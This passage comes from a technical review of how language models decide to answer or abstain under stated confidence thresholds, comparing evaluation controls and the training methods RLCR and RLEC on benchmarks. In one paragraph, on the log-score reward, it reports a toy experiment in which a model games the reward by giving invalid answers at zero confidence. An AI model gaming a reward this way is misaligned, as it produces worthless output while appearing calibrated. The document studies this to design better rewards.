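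This may also explain why the reward for abstaining had more effect than the error penalty in I-CALM. In Moon's study, however, raising the reward hardly changed anything, and Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters more than its size.

Differences in reasoning and question difficulty explain less of the gap between the studies' results. RiskEval's reasoning models hardly responded to the penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen responded to the threshold even though a limit of three output tokens prevented written reasoning. RiskEval also found little response on both very hard and very easy questions. Model size, training, whether the prompt states a threshold, and whether it encourages answering remain plausible explanations, but no experiment has varied all of them on the same questions.

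### Controls that locate the fault

An evaluator can locate a fault by taking steps out of the model's task and seeing whether the errors disappear.

| Control | Steps it takes out | Where any remaining error must arise |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes at which the estimate doesn't matter | Estimating | Finding the cutoff or acting on it |
| A candidate answer and its probability in the prompt | Forming the answer and estimating | Finding the cutoff or acting on it |
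| The threshold as a percentage | Finding the cutoff | Answering, estimating or acting |
| A program that applies the threshold to the model's stated number | Finding the cutoff and acting | Answering or estimating |

The simplest stakes of the first kind are at t = 0, where abstaining gains nothing, so abstentions can only come from a failure to follow the rule. On multiple-choice questions, the same is true of any threshold below the accuracy of a blind guess, provided the model knows that one option is right. Kalai and colleagues found that an explicit instruction could largely override a habit of abstaining. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without a rule, but to only 1.5% when told never to abstain. At the other extreme, a payoff of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one exposes a habit of answering.

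Moon also tested the models with the probability supplied in the prompt. Each prompt showed a model one of its own answers, the stated chance that the answer was correct (such as 80%), and the scoring rule. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining. Moon measured how much more often the models answered at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9 when the stated chance was 60% to 85%, where the two thresholds call for different choices. He then subtracted the same difference for stated chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the choice should be the same at both thresholds.

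A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 on this measure, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The models averaged 0.037. Even a gradual response centred on the right thresholds would score about 0.22, so the models had trouble following the rule even when they didn't need to estimate anything. But Moon read each choice from the probability of a single letter, so the models couldn't write out a calculation first. The better results with prompt chaining came from larger models that could.

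To test whether a model can work out the cutoff, an evaluator can state the same threshold in three ways. At t = 0.8, the first version gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 4 for a wrong one, the second gives 80% credit for abstaining, and the third tells the model to answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The best choices are the same in all three. If the model chooses well only in the third version, it probably has trouble deriving the cutoff. The reply that counts as abstaining has to be the same in all three versions, because one line about that reply changed Moon's results so much.

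Having a program apply the threshold shows how useful the model's confidence estimates are, but the result depends on how the evaluator calibrates them. Moon rescaled the probability that each model gave to its own answer being correct, and the program answered only when the rescaled probability was above the threshold. When he fitted the scale on the evaluation questions, the program clearly beat the models' own choices with the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When he fitted the scale on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program did worse than the models at 0.75. A fair comparison should therefore fit the scale on separate questions of the same kind. It should also include a policy of always abstaining, which several of the programs in RiskEval failed to beat.

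Testing several paraphrases of a prompt shows whether a result depends on its wording. Wu, Tam and colleagues averaged results over three wordings of each prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested Gemma with a paraphrase selected for high abstention. This is reasonable for studying how a model abstains, but it overstates how reliably the model does so. An evaluator measuring abstention should choose the wordings in advance and report the spread of results as well as the average.

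A prompt that encourages caution without stating a threshold is also a useful comparison. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used one that told the model it prefers saying it doesn't know over "risking a wrong answer". If such a line changes abstention as much as raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 does, the model may be responding to the prompt's tone rather than to the number.

### When nobody states a threshold

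All these controls depend on a stated rule, which users rarely provide. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without one are closer to real use, but they defend stating the rule by analogy to exams. Students in an exam know how wrong answers are scored, and they guess more freely than in everyday life. A model that has only encountered tests that reward guessing is, in their phrase, "always in exam mode". Stating the rule gives it a way to distinguish exams from everyday use.

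Without a stated rule, the model must also judge how bad an error would be before it can set a confidence threshold. General guidance leaves that judgment to the model. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any threshold between 0 and 1 fits this ranking.

In practice, the text often contains information about the stakes. Wu, Tam and colleagues give the example of a patient's record, where other illnesses may make a wrong decision much more harmful. An evaluator could test whether a model uses such information by describing the stakes in words and scoring its choices with penalties that experts have set in advance. Running the same questions with a stated threshold would then show whether the model misjudged the stakes or would have chosen badly anyway. Experts may disagree about the penalties, however, and a stated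 threshold avoids that problem.

The threshold changes meaning when longer answers can earn partial credit. Suppose abstaining earns t and an answer earns the share of its claims that are true. The best policy is then to answer when the expected share is above t. At t = 0.75, a model should give a 20-claim biography that it expects to be 80% true, even if it is certain that four of the claims are false. The threshold now applies to the answer's average accuracy, which may not be what a user who asks for 75% confidence wants.

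Even short replies can be hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues suggest adapting tests to handle hedged replies such as "I would guess", which don't fit neatly into right, wrong or abstaining. How replies are classified can change the score considerably. For the final version of OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon compared two scores that differed by 0.309 points, of which 0.273 came from whether the grader judged abstention from the whole reply or looked for an abstention phrase in its first sentence.

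The same problem arises when models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks, some of which called for abstention. In 17.8% of the runs that called for it, the model took none of the critical actions but gave no sign that it was declining. Counting these runs as half successes instead of failures hardly changed the models' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96). Counting them as full successes changed it more (0.81) and raised Kimi K2.5's combined score by 24 percentage points. *AgentAbstain* still counts them as failures because a silent stop gives the user nothing to act on.

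## Training for choices compared with training for stated numbers

Most of the models discussed so far had no special training in stating confidence or in following a threshold. Training is another way to test whether a model's choices and its stated probabilities depend on the same estimate of its chance of being right. If they do, training that improves the estimate for one purpose should also help with the other. Researchers have trained models for each purpose separately but have hardly tested whether the benefits carry over.

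### Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state accurate probabilities with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

y − (c − y)²,

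where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score. For an answer with a chance q of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = q, where it equals q². A better answer therefore always earns more on average, and the model can't gain by giving a bad answer that is easy to be calibrated about.

With some proper scoring rules, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. Damani and colleagues tested both rewards on a toy task where the model predicted the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the log score, the model gave an invalid answer with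 a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The log score didn't cause this problem on real questions.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, produced a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA. RLCR reduced this to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%) and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

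The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other benchmarks, the average calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training. On SimpleQA, where the RLCR model got 12% of the questions right, its error was still 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, ordinary training had the lower error (0.09 against 0.30) because that model stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% of these questions right.

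An RLCR model answers every question, so a separate program has to produce the abstentions by comparing each stated confidence with t and withholding answers whose confidence is below it. The RLCR reward is exactly twice this program's score on the balanced-stakes scale, averaged over all thresholds. A perfectly trained RLCR model combined with the program would therefore make the same choices as a behaviorally calibrated model, but the RLCR model itself would never be given a threshold or choose whether to answer.

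### The first attempt to train on stated thresholds

In work first released in December 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed, an AI research group, tried to train models directly on the choice to answer or abstain. They called their method explicit risk thresholding. For each training question, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The reward penalized wrong answers by the amount that matched the threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024.

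The model gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but its abstention rate was almost the same at every threshold. It even declined questions at t = 0, where it often did worse than a model with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attributed this fixed level of caution to the noise that comes from training on so many thresholds at once.

They switched to stated confidence with an outside rule. One of their rewards, which gives every threshold equal weight, is equivalent to RLCR's. In another variant, the model states no confidence, so it is taken from the critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward during training. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, the set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column gives the signal-to-noise gain, which measures how much abstention raises the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

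| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.084 |
| Same, ordinary training | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.101 |
| Same, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.802 |
| Same, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

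The small model became much better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A gain of 0.802 means that, averaged over all thresholds, its ratio of right to wrong answers was 2.2 times its ratio at t = 0. GPT-5's ratio grew by a factor of only 1.2, but it started much higher. Over all thresholds, GPT-5 would still give about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

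Training on mathematics also lowered the model's calibration error on SimpleQA, from 0.821 to 0.459. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but clearly higher than Grok-4's 0.307, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. The trained model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so its stated confidence probably still averaged about 50%. The critic's estimates transferred less well, with an error of 0.665.

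Wu and colleagues also trained models to rate each step of a solution, so a reader could see which steps were doubtful without losing the rest. They knew only whether the final answer was right, so in one version they used the lowest step rating as the confidence in the whole solution. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.788. Rating steps is closer to the broad definition of behavioral calibration, which covers longer responses, although the model marks doubtful claims instead of leaving them out.

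### A wider use of the term

Wu and colleagues conclude that their models satisfy behavioral calibration, but they use the term more broadly than Kalai and colleagues, who meant that the model itself applies the stated threshold. Under the broader use, a model can qualify by stating accurate probabilities, even if it would ignore any threshold in its prompt.

The wider use also makes some of the tests trivial. If a program answers whenever the stated confidence c is at least the threshold t, the choices are always nested and coverage can't rise with t, even if the stated numbers are random. Checking that selective accuracy is at least t is still a real test, but it tests the reported confidence.

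### How RLEC made the threshold matter

In October 2026, He and colleagues traced the earlier failure to the training algorithm, which samples several responses to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. When the responses earn only two different rewards, for example because some are wrong and the rest abstain, a loss of 9 points then counts no more than a loss of 1.

Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), leaves out the division. The largest penalties would then dominate training, so RLEC gradually moves from the error-penalty scale to the balanced-stakes scale. This shift changes how much each threshold influences training, but the best choices stay the same.

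When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again abstained at nearly the same rate at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which supports their diagnosis. But a version without the division that used the balanced scale from the start also failed to distinguish the thresholds, so the division isn't the whole explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and the modified HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, its right answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 and its wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10. If it had declined the additional questions at random, its selective accuracy would have stayed near 68%, so it was more likely to get those questions wrong than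 the ones it still answered. But 81% is below the 90% required at t = 0.9, so the model would have scored higher at that threshold by declining every question.

Results from the larger model give some evidence that its choices to answer or abstain also depend on its ability. He and colleagues raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 in training and testing, and the model's accuracy on AIME when required to answer rose from 27% to 39%. On mathematics problems from the same source as the training data, it also abstained less at high thresholds, as it should if it is more likely to be right.

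### RLEC and RLCR on the same benchmarks

He and colleagues also trained RLCR models of both sizes and had a program apply the threshold to the models' stated confidence. When the models had to answer every question, the RLEC and RLCR models of each size differed in average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The table gives average overconfidence (how far selective accuracy falls below t, where lower is better) and the mean score on the balanced-stakes scale. Pooled figures count every question equally, and the other figures count every benchmark equally.

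| Model | Overconfidence, pooled | Overconfidence, by benchmark | Score, pooled | Score, by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLCR and program | 0.090 | 0.156 | 0.235 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 0.013 | 0.114 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| 30B, RLCR and program | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

At 4B, RLCR has the higher score and RLEC the lower overconfidence, which He and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But RLCR's pooled overconfidence probably reflects caution. It is exactly 0.090, the same value as on four individual benchmarks. Selective accuracy counts as 0 when a model answers nothing, so a model that declines everything at t = 0.9 and meets the other nine thresholds gets 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.090. The 4B RLCR model therefore probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more and met every threshold at which it answered anything.

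RLCR also scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks at this size, all except AIME and HotpotQA. He and colleagues tried other reward schedules for RLEC, but none matched RLCR's average score.

At 30B, RLEC had better averages on both measures, but RLCR scored slightly higher on MATH-500, AIME, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Almost all of RLEC's lead in the per-benchmark scores comes from two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA-Verified (−0.132 against RLCR's −0.311) and AA-Omniscience (−0.015 against −0.173), because the differences on the other six benchmarks nearly cancel out.

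The two larger models had similar risk-coverage curves. RLEC's was slightly better in the pooled results, and RLCR's was slightly better when each benchmark counted equally. RLEC's higher scores therefore seem to come mainly from better-placed cutoffs rather than a better ranking of which answers to trust.

The comparison may understate what RLCR can do. For RLCR, He and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to assess its confidence but didn't require the separate written analysis that Damani and colleagues used. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Also, because He and colleagues trained each model only once, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

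### Control in steps of a hundredth

Although the RLCR prompt allowed any number of decimals, every confidence the model stated was a multiple of 0.1. A program therefore makes the same choices at t = 0.81 as at t = 0.89, and a user who requires 95% gets only answers with a stated confidence of 1.

RLEC doesn't have this limit, because the threshold, t, is in the prompt. As t increased in steps of 0.01 on 60 AIME problems, abstention rose fairly steadily, apart from small reversals that He and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. Selective accuracy generally met the threshold. The trend continued smoothly from 0.91 to 0.95, although training had used no threshold above 0.9.

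The coarse numbers lower the average score only slightly, however. Rounding an otherwise perfect confidence to the nearest tenth moves the cutoff by at most 0.05. The loss grows with the square of that shift, so it is at most about 0.001 points per question. RLEC's lead at 30B is at least 20 times as large, so it can't come from finer steps. Averaging several stated numbers would also give values between the tenths. Damani and colleagues did this by sampling several analyses of the same answer, which slightly improved the Brier score.

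### Low accuracy on obscure facts

On SimpleQA-Verified, neither method came close to meeting the thresholds. At 4B, average overconfidence was 0.396 for RLCR and 0.381 for RLEC. At 30B, it was 0.367 for RLCR and 0.368 for RLEC. A model that answered every question wrongly would score 0.45, the average of the ten thresholds.

At 30B, the RLEC and RLCR models had nearly equal overconfidence but answered very different shares of the questions. The RLEC model's overconfidence of 0.368 implies that its selective accuracy averaged about 9% over the thresholds above 0. It got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything, so the answers it kept were hardly better than those it withheld. The same calculation gives about 9% for the RLCR model. Combining each model's overconfidence with its score shows that the RLEC model answered roughly 38% of the questions and the RLCR model roughly 87%, averaged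 across thresholds with the most weight on high ones.

RLEC's model had therefore learned to be more cautious about obscure facts, but not to identify the few it knew. This caution avoided more than half the loss from always answering, but RLEC still scored −0.132, whereas declining every question with t above 0 would have scored about 0.01.

Average overconfidence also doesn't reveal that the 4B version couldn't distinguish the thresholds. That version's average overconfidence by benchmark was 0.109, slightly lower than the final version's 0.114. Its lower score (0.136 against 0.153) does reflect the problem.

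### Whether one skill brings the other

He and colleagues prompted RLEC's model to assess its confidence but didn't ask it for a probability, so it isn't known whether any probabilities it stated would be accurate or would agree with its choices.

The closest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. This sets a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. They then told the model never to abstain and measured its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training and 0.69 after RLCR.

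Training on choices therefore somewhat improved the ranking of the stated numbers, even though no reward depended on them, but the numbers remained far too high. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that point. RLEC's many thresholds could teach finer distinctions, so this result doesn't show what confidence a model trained with RLEC would state.

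The reverse transfer, from stating accurate numbers to making choices, is also untested. In the comparison by He and colleagues, a program always made the choices for the RLCR models. Putting a threshold in an RLCR model's prompt would test whether the model can use its own accurate numbers to decide when to abstain.

It is also unclear how well RLEC's skill generalizes, because He and colleagues trained and tested it with one prompt, which states the required confidence directly. A model could learn how cautious to be at each number without being able to work out the threshold from a scoring rule. Presenting the same stakes as a penalty for errors or as credit for abstaining would test this. Asking for the model's confidence in a separate call would show whether the number it states for each question matches the threshold at which it stops answering that question.
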